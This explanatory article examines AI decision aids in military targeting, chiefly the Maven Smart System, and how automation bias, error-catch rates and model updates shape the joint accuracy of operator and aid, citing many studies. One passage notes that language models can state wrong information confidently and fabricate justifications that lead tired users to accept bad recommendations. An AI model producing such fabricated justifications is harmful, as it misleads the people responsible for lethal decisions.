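# AI Decision Aids in Military Command: How Their Design Shapes Human Judgement

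## What military decision aids do and how people misuse their advice

A military decision aid, or decision-support system, is software that informs or recommends a decision which a person then makes. Armed forces use these aids to combine intelligence from many sensors, label objects in images, propose targets and draft plans. Many now include large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The person who receives the output keeps the authority to act on it and is responsible for the result, so an aid's value depends on both its quality and how that person uses it.

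In the summer of 2020, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps were examining satellite images at their command post in North Carolina. An AI program had just scanned the same images and selected one target, a decommissioned tank, which the soldiers had to confirm or reject. They confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, as OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) recounts. The soldiers were right, but they might have agreed because they recognised a tank or because the software had already marked it as one, and the system would have sent the same message in either case.

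### Four jobs

The program in North Carolina classified an object and recommended it as a target. Decision aids also fuse data and generate courses of action, the candidate plans that a staff presents to its commander.

Fusion comes first because the other jobs depend on it. Drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written reports arrive in formats that do not fit together. Analysts used to consult several disconnected systems, and sometimes printouts from terminals in different places, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, estimated that analysts spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. A fused map recommends nothing, yet it still steers judgement,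 since an operator will rarely weigh a report that never reached the screen. (An operator, here and throughout, is anyone who works with an aid's output, from a junior analyst to a commander.)

Classification means labeling something a sensor has picked up, for example as a tank, truck, airliner or launcher. The argument for automating it is the volume of data. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Military Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which the Maven software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. These figures are too old to describe current models, but the effect of conditions on accuracy is still relevant.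 *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps saw an algorithm get worse when the weather shifted, and worked with the developers to improve it.

An aid that makes recommendations ranks the options. It may put one target above another, or list the aircraft and launchers that could strike a given target, sorted by distance or time.

Generating courses of action is the most ambitious job. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, examined two possible uses: resupplying Army artillery with ammunition, and planning the daily programme of air sorties, which has run on a 72-hour timeline for decades. It concluded that aids could make both processes faster and more flexible with fewer people, but would introduce new risks. A separate CSET report on aids for commanders gives one reason for caution. Some predictions,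 such as whether a jet has the fuel to reach a target, rest on physical laws. Predictions about people, such as what the enemy will do next week, have neither accurate models nor directly observed data to rest on. A planner who doubts such a forecast has nothing comparable to the picture that an analyst can look at to check a label.

### Who handles the output, and when

Four kinds of operator usually work on a target before anyone fires. An intelligence analyst identifies the object. A targeting officer makes the case for striking it and matches it to a weapon. A legal adviser judges whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The commander, or someone with delegated authority, decides whether to strike. US joint doctrine organizes their work into a six-phase cycle.

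1. The commander sets objectives and limits: what the strikes should achieve and what is off limits. An aid contributes little here beyond the picture of the situation.
2. Analysts develop targets. They find candidates, work out what each one is and why it matters, and put the survivors in order of priority after vetting. Fusion and classification enter at this point.
3. The staff compare weapons, estimating what each would do to the target and to anyone nearby. Aids that rank strike options belong here.
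4. The commander decides and assigns forces. By now the aid's earlier output has become part of a finished package.
5. Units plan the mission, confirm that the target is still valid, and strike. For targets that appear at short notice the staff run a compressed loop inside this phase (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and an aid may support every step of it.
6. Analysts assess the damage and advise whether to strike again. Software can compare images from before and after, and store the findings.

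How much an aid contributes depends on the kind of target. Planners select deliberate targets in advance. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that these targets normally come from a list that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, maintains and military lawyers scrutinise, and that people review them again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. By that account, AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) describes a larger role for AI, citing senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Both accounts can be true, because staff must still decide the order in which to work through a human-made list, and an aid can influence that decision.

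The cycle includes several human checks, but they are reassuring only if each reviewer examines the evidence afresh. The lawyer can receive a wrong label from phase two as an established fact about the target, and the commander can see it as one line in a package that three people have already cleared.

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System does all four jobs, and more public information is available about it than about most military software. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, took over and has remained the main contractor. The system has expanded from identifying objects to fusing data on shared maps, tracking targets and recommending available weapons (DefenseScoop, 2026).

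CSIS reports that Central Command's version of the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources say the number has risen considerably since. Computer-vision models, programs trained to recognise objects in images, search the satellite and drone feeds. The user sees a map with layers that can be switched on and off, and live imagery with a yellow box around each possible target. After selecting a box, the user can see which aircraft or other strike assets are in the area, compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike, and then watch the result through the same feeds. Users see only what their role and clearance allow.

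Before Maven, this took eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. Putting everything on one screen removes copying errors, but it also removes chances for another person to notice something odd in the data. In trials, the chain has become very short. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* describes a soldier approving targeting information on a phone or tablet, after which the software can connect the sensor to the weapon.

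Language models came later and do not draw the yellow boxes. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said that they can find patterns over time in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions, and help develop courses of action. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists tools for querying documents that users upload, building specialised assistants, and searching the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. When the Minab strike raised public questions about Anthropic's model Claude, then the language model inside Maven, Defense One (2026) objected to the idea that a chatbot was running operations and pointed out that Claude was one part of a larger system. Scientific American said that Claude summarised information and could not fire weapons.

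Summaries written by language models can mislead. The CSET report on aids for commanders warns that these models present wrong information confidently, fabricate justifications, and can make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation. An image-recognition tool that misidentifies a truck only draws a yellow box around it, but a language model can also explain in a paragraph why the truck is a launcher, and a tired reader may take its fluency for evidence.

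By autumn 2026, Maven had become general infrastructure. It grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 in September, according to a senior official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Defense One, 2026) reports that all US combatant commands use it and that the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budget data; the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it had already replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. A March memo ordered that Maven become a program of record, meaning a formal acquisition programme with its own place in the budget. NATO's version reached full technical operational capability on June 22 (NATO, 2026), and a wider licence for the Marine Corps took effect on October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart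 System account access*). The Pentagon office that oversees Maven is now called the Super Intelligence Office (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

The models inside Maven have changed too. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. In September, Under Secretary Emil Michael said all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, named the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that users who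 build applications pick the model themselves.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure about Maven comes from Probasco. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 staff using Maven, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in US military history.

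This figure for output per person is impressive, but it doesn't show how many of the targets the cell approved were wrong, or how many wrong suggestions the soldiers caught. The settings also differ, since the 2003 cell worked in a war, while Scarlet Dragon ranges from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. The headcount excludes the engineers from the 21 or more companies that were developing the system alongside the cell. General Erik Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting, which let the developers change direction quickly. Designers can aim for speed and output or for the joint result of person and machine, and there are arguments for both.

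Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, and 13,000 in 38 days. Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If this vendor's claim is accurate, and the two weeks were ten eight-hour days, planning labour has fallen from four hours per strike to about 14 seconds. Nobody can examine the evidence on a target in 14 seconds, so it is either examined elsewhere in the process or not at all. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgement, but gives figures only for the speed. According to GZERO Media (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson, who published a book on Maven in 2026, says that language models raised the system's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, and that the ability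 to verify or cross-check is eroding as the pace rises.

### Relying too much and too little

*Automation bias* is relying on an aid more than its accuracy warrants, and it leads to two kinds of mistake. In a *commission error*, the operator acts on wrong advice. For example, the software labels a farm truck as a missile launcher, and the analyst confirms it. In an *omission error*, the operator misses something because the aid did not flag it, as when the software fails to detect a launcher under a camouflage net and the analyst moves on to the next image. Omission errors are harder to study afterwards because there is no decision for an investigator to look up.

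*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite fault, rejecting an aid's advice even though it is good enough to follow. For example, a targeting officer might see the software mistake a shadow for a vehicle, then redo every later classification by hand while real vehicles drive away. Scepticism becomes aversion only when a person relies on an aid less than its accuracy justifies. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first, which is a sensible response to any aid that is right 60 percent of the time.

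A force instead wants *calibrated trust*, which rises and falls with the aid's reliability in the case at hand. An analyst with calibrated trust accepts vehicle detections in clear daylight after a glance and inspects every one in fog. Analysts can't calibrate their trust from an average accuracy figure alone. Someone who knew only that Maven scored 60 percent overall would have trusted it twice as much as it deserved in bad weather.

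Calibration also takes time, and a change of software can undo it. Every AI model fails in its own ways, as Scientific American notes, and people who had worked with Claude for months had to start again with its successors. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better and found xAI's Grok much faster, but these opinions don't show whether the users know when the new models are likely to be wrong.

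*Situational awareness* is a person's grasp of what is present, what it means and what will probably happen next. For example, a watch officer with situational awareness knows that the contact on the screen is an airliner, that it is climbing along a normal route, and that it will be out of range in four minutes. An operator can lose this awareness even while the aid performs well, because confirming boxes one at a time does not require understanding the whole situation. The loss becomes apparent when the aid fails and the operator has to take over.

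### Why a reliable aid can make errors harder to catch

People often make fewer mistakes with a more accurate aid, but its remaining errors can be harder to catch than those of a less accurate one. The reasons have more to do with attention than with laziness.

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments on automation bias and complacency, which is the failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. They found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. In a targeting cell, for example, an analyst has radio calls to answer, a report to write and a queue of detections to confirm. Each careful check takes a minute. If the software is wrong one time in ten, the checks turn up a mistake every ten minutes or so and feel worthwhile.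 If it is wrong one time in a thousand, the analyst can check for two working days and find nothing, while the radio goes unanswered. Attending to the radio instead is reasonable almost every time. Because mistakes are so rare, the analyst also gets little practice in recognising them.

Automation bias can occur without a heavy workload. In a 2016 review comparing research from human factors and health care, Lyell and Coiera also found it in people doing a single task when the aid's output was complicated to verify. Much intelligence work fits that description.

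How much this matters depends on the *error-catch rate*, the share of the aid's wrong outputs that the operator corrects. In an invented example, an aid makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Wary operators catch 80 of those, so 20 get through. A better aid makes only 20 errors in 1,000, but its operators expect it to be right and catch only 5, so 15 get through. The software makes four-fifths fewer errors, but the number that get past the operators falls by only a quarter. If the operators stopped checking altogether, all 20 would get through, and the better software would not reduce wrong strikes at all.

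The better aid therefore still lets through fewer errors per target, so keeping people alert is not a good reason to keep software mediocre. But if the better aid also lets the same staff process five times as many targets, as Manson reports for Maven with language models, then 75 errors get through in the time that used to produce 20.

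## Choosing what to optimise: the machine's score or the joint result

A team that designs or buys a decision aid must choose which measure to improve. In *performance-optimised design*, developers try to increase the aid's own accuracy, speed or output. In *human-centred design*, they build the aid around the operator's task and limits and judge it by *joint performance*, the quality of the decisions that operator and aid reach together. The two aims often call for the same work, because a more accurate aid usually helps its operator. They conflict when a change that raises the aid's score also makes its remaining errors harder to catch, or when the budget covers a better model or a better way of checking it, but not both.

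### The case for the machine's score

Speed matters in combat because the enemy sets the deadline. An air-defence officer who needs 50 seconds to identify a missile that arrives in 40 will be too late. In a January strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, the Secretary applied the same reasoning to the whole force, telling senior leaders that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also ordered metrics for deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, but none for how often operators catch an aid's mistakes.

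Better models also leave fewer errors for people to catch. A software improvement reaches every user at once, whereas instructors have to train each new operator separately, and trained operators still get tired on night shifts.

Human overrides can also make results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. The software alone was right 73 percent of the time, and people alone were right 55 percent of the time. People who saw the software's answer before deciding were right 69 percent of the time. They must have overruled right answers more often than wrong ones, by four in every hundred reviews. If accuracy were all that mattered, using the software alone would have been better.

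### The case for the joint result

The opposing argument, for optimising the joint result, is that a person makes the final decision. An analyst can correct a wrong label before it does harm, or reject a right one and lose its benefit. The aid's own score therefore predicts the outcome only if operators treat every aid's advice in the same way, and they don't. CSET advises commanders to ask what the person and machine can do as a single system in a given context.

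An aid can be useful without being very accurate if it makes different mistakes from the operator. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) treats this as a question of reliability, where the system fails only when the person and the AI miss the same hazard. Suppose a watch officer misses 10 hazards in 100 and the software misses 35. If their misses are unrelated, an average of only 3.5 hazards in 100 will be missed by both. This calculation ignores false alarms and assumes that the officer keeps looking independently. It is also optimistic to assume unrelated misses in war, since good camouflage can fool both the officer and the software.

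A hiring experiment challenges the case for performance-optimised design. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua paid 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and randomly varied the quality of the AI that advised them. The recruiters knew how good their AI was. Those with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI, because they spent less time and effort and more often simply accepted the recommended candidate.

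His mathematical model shows how this can happen. The recruiter sees the machine's signal and can either follow it or spend effort to find out the truth. Checking is worth the effort only when the signal leaves enough doubt. A recruiter with a useless machine always checks and so always gets it right, while a perfect machine needs no checking. Between these extremes, a better machine leaves less doubt, so the recruiter checks less and some errors get through. Over some range, improving the machine therefore makes the joint result worse, and past that range further improvement makes it better again. The assumption that effort always reveals the truth is generous to people, but Dell'Acqua argues that the same tension remains if effort only improves the odds of finding it.

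### Calculating joint accuracy

For a choice between two answers, such as military or civilian, three numbers determine the joint result: the aid's accuracy, *a*; the operator's error-catch rate, *c*; and the operator's *false-override rate*, *f*. The false-override rate is the share of the aid's correct outputs that the operator rejects.

joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first term counts the right outputs the operator accepts, and the second counts the wrong ones the operator fixes. In a hypothetical comparison, Aid A is less accurate but displays its evidence in a way that makes checking easy, while Aid B is more accurate and its operators have mostly stopped checking.

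| Per 1,000 outputs | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|
| Aid's accuracy (*a*) | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| False-override rate (*f*) | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Error-catch rate (*c*) | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Wrong outputs | 80 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs that get through | 24 | 45 |
| Right outputs rejected | 28 | 19 |
| Joint accuracy | 0.948 | 0.936 |

Aid B is more accurate than Aid A on its own, but its operators reach worse decisions and let through nearly twice as many of the aid's errors. If B's operators continue to behave as they do, its joint result will match A's when 0.98*a* + 0.10(1 − *a*) = 0.948, where *a* is B's accuracy. This gives *a* ≈ 0.964, so B's developers would have to remove more than a quarter of its remaining errors to match A. For its operators to let through as few errors as A's do, B would need an accuracy of about 97.3 percent.

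The same numbers also support the other side of the argument. Aid B without an operator is right 95 percent of the time, which is better than B with its operator and slightly better than A with its operator. An operator improves accuracy only by correcting more errors than they introduce, that is, if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *af*. When the aid is 95 percent accurate, the catch rate must be more than 19 times the false-override rate. At 99 percent, it must be more than 99 times as high, so an operator who wrongly rejects one in a hundred correct outputs improves accuracy only by catching more than 99 percent of the aid's errors. As models improve, it will be harder for human review to increase accuracy.

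But accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, and in war mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Suppose the outputs are strike nominations, and accepting a wrong one does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Aid A with its operator then causes 268 units of harm per 1,000 outputs, B with its operator 469, and B alone 500. A does far better, and B still does less harm with its inattentive operator than without. Suppose instead that the outputs are missile warnings, and rejecting a true one does ten times as much harm as accepting a false one. A with its operator then causes 300 units, B with its operator 235, and B alone only 50, so letting the operator overrule B does more harm than good.

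A buyer can find the accuracy in a vendor's test report, but has to measure the other two rates with real operators, for example by planting known errors in a trial. Guessing is risky because these rates vary so much. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a team of AI agents detected 12 percent of the sub-agents' errors in two experiments and 26 percent in a third. The agents also caught errors themselves, so these figures don't measure human vigilance alone, but they make aid B's 10 percent seem more plausible. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with advice from two AIs. Wrong advice led them to abandon a right answer only 1.7 percent of the time, but more than 10 percent of the time when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. A targeting cell that takes agreement between two detection models as confirmation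 could be misled in the same way, especially if the models were trained on similar data.

### What happens when people and AI work together

Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, including the hotel-review experiment. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

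The average combines two opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the better of the two (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). A bird-identification task from the same set of experiments as the hotel reviews is an example of the first result. The software scored 73 percent, as it had on the reviews, but people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with its help, so they must have corrected at least 63 percent of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the software.

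Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, but language models have not changed the pattern on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People working with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53. They did worse than the better of person and AI by 0.35, although only 171 of the effects allowed that comparison. Combinations did better when person and AI handled different parts of the task. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this analysis, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors.

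A defender of human-centred design can fairly reply that if law or policy requires a person to make the decision, an aid should be judged by whether the person does better with it than without it, rather than against the better of person or machine alone. Aids do help by that measure. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point, and add that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even where the AI is more accurate on average. The meta-analyses don't show whether people do prevent such errors.

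Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, examined how much people can help a stronger model. They compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on questions about facts, long texts, specialist knowledge and deception. The AI was right 68.9 percent of the time, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9 percent of the time. A rule that chose between the two answers according to their confidence reached 69.3 percent. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so even a perfect rule would have gained only about nine points over the AI alone. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, their accuracy rose by 17 points where its main answer was right but by a statistically insignificant 5 where it was wrong, so the help did little to raise the error-catch rate. The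 participants were members of the public, however, and an imagery analyst with ten years' experience would probably contribute more.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then in conversation with a language model. People averaged 55.5 percent alone and GPT-4o averaged 71 percent, and the pair scored higher than either. People improved even on questions that the model could not solve alone. In a second dataset, where people received a recommendation and an explanation but could not reply, they did worse than unaided people on every item the AI got wrong. A yellow box on a map is also advice that the user cannot question. The models in the first dataset are old, and nobody was answering in combat, but the contrast suggests that being able to question an aid helps people find its mistakes.

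Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested an aid built for checking. Reviewers in debt cases had to confirm seven legal requirements from about 55 pages of filings. The aid gave a recommendation on each requirement, with quotations linked to the original pages. Law students who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it, and 26 percent faster. They caught most of the aid's mistakes and scored slightly higher than the aid alone on six of the seven requirements, though these margins were too small to be statistically reliable. Checking a quotation is faster than finding it, so the human-centred design saved time, contrary to a common assumption about such designs.

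Practice with feedback may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the first meta-analysis. Joint results tended to be better in studies that told participants whether their decisions had been right. Explanations were associated with better joint results when participants got this feedback, and with worse ones when they didn't. This is a problem for targeting, because the truth about a strike can take weeks to emerge and may never reach the analyst who confirmed the label.

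### Training a model for its user

If the joint result is what counts, developers could in principle train the model on it directly. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, tried this for a user who either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem alone. A right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β points, and solving the problem oneself costs λ points in effort. If the person is right with probability *p*, a rational user accepts the AI's answer whenever its confidence is at least

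*p* − λ/(1 + β)

For a perfect solver with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 75 percent confidence. If the penalty for a mistake is five points, the threshold rises to about 92 percent. Below the threshold, the AI's accuracy doesn't matter because the user will ignore its answer. The training method therefore gives up accuracy there to produce more correct answers above the threshold.

Optimising for the joint result improved one measure of the team's performance. On a dataset for predicting deaths in hospital, a simple model trained this way lost 0.4 points of accuracy, while the expected value of the team's decisions rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But that expected value depends on how confident the model was in the right answer. When Bansal and colleagues counted right and wrong decisions instead, the value fell from 0.800 to 0.765, and it also fell on their other three real-world datasets.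 The users were also simulated and perfectly rational. The paper makes a good case that the most accurate model need not be the best partner, but it doesn't give a procurement office a reliable way to train a better one.

### Updates that raise accuracy and lower performance

Operators learn where an aid fails, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which online workers each judged 150 objects with advice from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and working out the answer without the AI earned nothing. Workers could make money only by learning which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85 percent. Workers earned more when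 the new version made no new kinds of error, but when it failed on objects that the old version had handled well, they did worse than workers who had received no update.

To detect this problem in advance, the researchers proposed a *compatibility score*, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. A new version can be more accurate overall and still have a low score. In an invented example, the old version labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly and the new one 850. If the new one gets only 720 of the original 800 right, compatibility is 90 percent, and there are 80 new errors on cases where operators had learned to relax their checking. In the researchers' tests, retraining on more data improved every model, but compatibility ranged from 40 to 76 percent. They could raise it by adding a penalty during training for errors on cases the old version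 got right. Up to a point, this barely reduced accuracy, but raising compatibility further reduced it more.

The experiment used coloured boxes and predates modern language models, but the problem is more pressing now. The January 2026 memo requires the Department of War to be able to field the newest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Maven's users have already had to change language models once this year. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), which examines the same problem in medicine, notes that team performance eventually recovers after such a change, but that the relearning period can be dangerous. Users may not notice that they need to relearn anything. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites evidence that people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse.

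A force could keep the 30-day rule and still reduce the disruption from updates by running the old and new versions on the same archive of cases and showing operators which cases only the new one gets wrong. It could also delay updates for a unit in the middle of an operation. The comparison is harder for a language model that writes free text, because someone has to decide what counts as the same answer.

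### When each aim wins

When operators have no time to check the machine's output, designers should optimise the machine's own score. Operators will catch almost none of its errors, whatever the display looks like, and their hurried overrides will be mostly random. Close-range missile defence is the clearest example. Sorting a day's satellite imagery is another, because nobody could look at all of it, though someone should still check an occasional sample of the images the software discards.

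The case for optimising the joint result is stronger when the operator knows something the aid doesn't. A liaison officer may have heard this morning that a humanitarian convoy is using a road the software associates with rocket launchers. CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail in conditions that differ from their training data, and that data about combat is scarce, so older intelligence methods that draw on a richer understanding of the situation can be more valuable. The aid should make it easy for the operator to add such knowledge, even if that makes it somewhat slower to use. The hotel reviews are the better guide when the operator sees only what the software sees, and sees it less well.

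Irreversible errors are another reason to optimise the joint result, provided that accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice. A planner can reroute a supply truck an hour later, so it is reasonable to buy a fast aid that makes a few more errors. A strike on the wrong building cannot be undone, so a few minutes of checking are worthwhile unless the delay itself puts people in danger. A system like Maven does both kinds of work, so a buyer who sets one goal for the whole system will get the balance wrong for some tasks.

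For much of a commander's work, neither score is available. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) distinguishes problems whose options and outcomes people can list in advance from problems whose goals and alternatives are themselves uncertain. Identifying a vehicle as a tank is a problem of the first kind, while deciding whether to hold a town or withdraw to the river is one of the second, with no answer key from which to calculate *a*, *f* or *c*. A test can simplify the question until one answer counts as correct, but it then leaves out the hardest part, working out what the choice is about. For these decisions, a buyer has to look at whether the aid helped the staff find options and doubts they would otherwise have missed.

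## Finding out whether the users trust too much or too little

Before choosing a remedy, a designer needs to know whether the intended users trust the aid too much or too little, because two units can make opposite mistakes with the same aid. Suppose the aid gives 1,000 recommendations and 900 are right. A trusting unit catches 20 of the 100 wrong ones and rejects 9 of the right ones. A wary unit catches 80 of the wrong ones but rejects 225 of the right ones. A rule that made everyone stop and look for reasons to refuse would help the trusting unit. It would probably make matters worse in the wary unit, which already rejects a quarter of the right recommendations.

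Researchers can test whether users trust an aid too much or too little by having participants give an answer, see the aid's advice and then give a final answer. This is better than asking people whether they trust AI, because they may not act as they say. A participant who drops a right answer for wrong advice has made a commission error, and one who keeps a wrong answer despite right advice may be showing algorithm aversion. The advice has to be wrong some of the time, because otherwise a participant who agrees with everything would appear to have excellent judgement.

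### People who know a little about AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used this method with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the next ten rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to look and could see only some of the aircraft's features clearly. After they gave a first answer, a supposed teammate offered advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. In some rounds no advice arrived and the first answer stood.

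Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People at the bottom of the index changed their answer 20 percent of the time, people in the middle 25 percent, and people at the top 16 percent. With familiarity alone, the rate rose more steeply, from 19 percent to 29, then fell to 22. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding. The peak was close to the average score, so the people most inclined to follow the AI were ordinary members of the public.

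These rates measure how often people changed their minds, though, which is the right response to good advice. Better evidence of overreliance comes from participants who had scored badly in practice. Horowitz and Kahn looked at how often AI advice moved these people from a wrong answer to a right one, or from a right answer to a wrong one. Among those with the least AI background, only about half of these changes were from wrong to right, which is what blind acceptance would produce. Among those with the most, nearly 70 percent were. Few participants were at the top of the background scale, however, since only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

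How often participants changed their answer after AI advice also varied with their skill at the task. Those who got every practice round wrong changed it more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score. The perfect scorers followed a well-tested AI more often than one still in testing (20 percent against 16), while the poor scorers treated the two about the same.

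An experiment by the National Intelligence University (2023), which trains US intelligence staff, found a similar split. People who rated themselves as non-experts were more likely to accept an AI's recommendations when these looked different each time, while self-rated experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. A headquarters with both kinds of people may have some who trust the AI too much and others who trust it too little, and an average across its staff would hide both problems.

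### West Point cadets and civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets were volunteers from a compulsory course and earned a tiny bonus towards their grade. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted commission errors only in the easier rounds, where a participant could check the aircraft against a guide and see that the advice was wrong.

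| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed answer to follow wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not change answer after right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0 and 3.9 percent are shares of all the rounds in the first row. The advice was right in about half of those rounds, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in them. The last row comes from a regression, a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. It used only the 870 rounds with wrong advice. Removing the other half of the rounds roughly doubles the rates, from 9 percent to 18 and from 4 percent to 8. These larger figures are the better guide to what operators will do when an aid errs.

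Subtracting these percentages from 100 does not give the share of the AI's errors that participants caught. If a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI then gave the same answer, the participant had no reason to change it. This does not count as following the advice, even though the participant missed the error.

The figures of about 45 percent are harder to interpret because, judging by the counts, they seem to include everyone whose first answer was already right and who kept it. Right advice came in only about half of the rounds, so 45 percent of all rounds is about 90 percent of the rounds with right advice. Most of these people can't have been rejecting advice, although Kahn and colleagues call the figures algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

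Two nearly equal percentages could hide a large difference in how well cadets and civilians used good advice. As a rough calculation, suppose first answers in these rounds were as accurate as in practice, 77 percent for cadets and 52 percent for civilians. Cadets got right advice about 258 times. Their first answer would then have been wrong in about 59 of those cases, and they kept it in about 30, or half. Civilians would have started with a wrong answer and got right advice about 382 times, and they kept the wrong answer about 304 times, or 80 percent. The assumption is generous, because the practice rounds had no time limit, but the cadets may have been better at taking good advice as well as at refusing bad advice.

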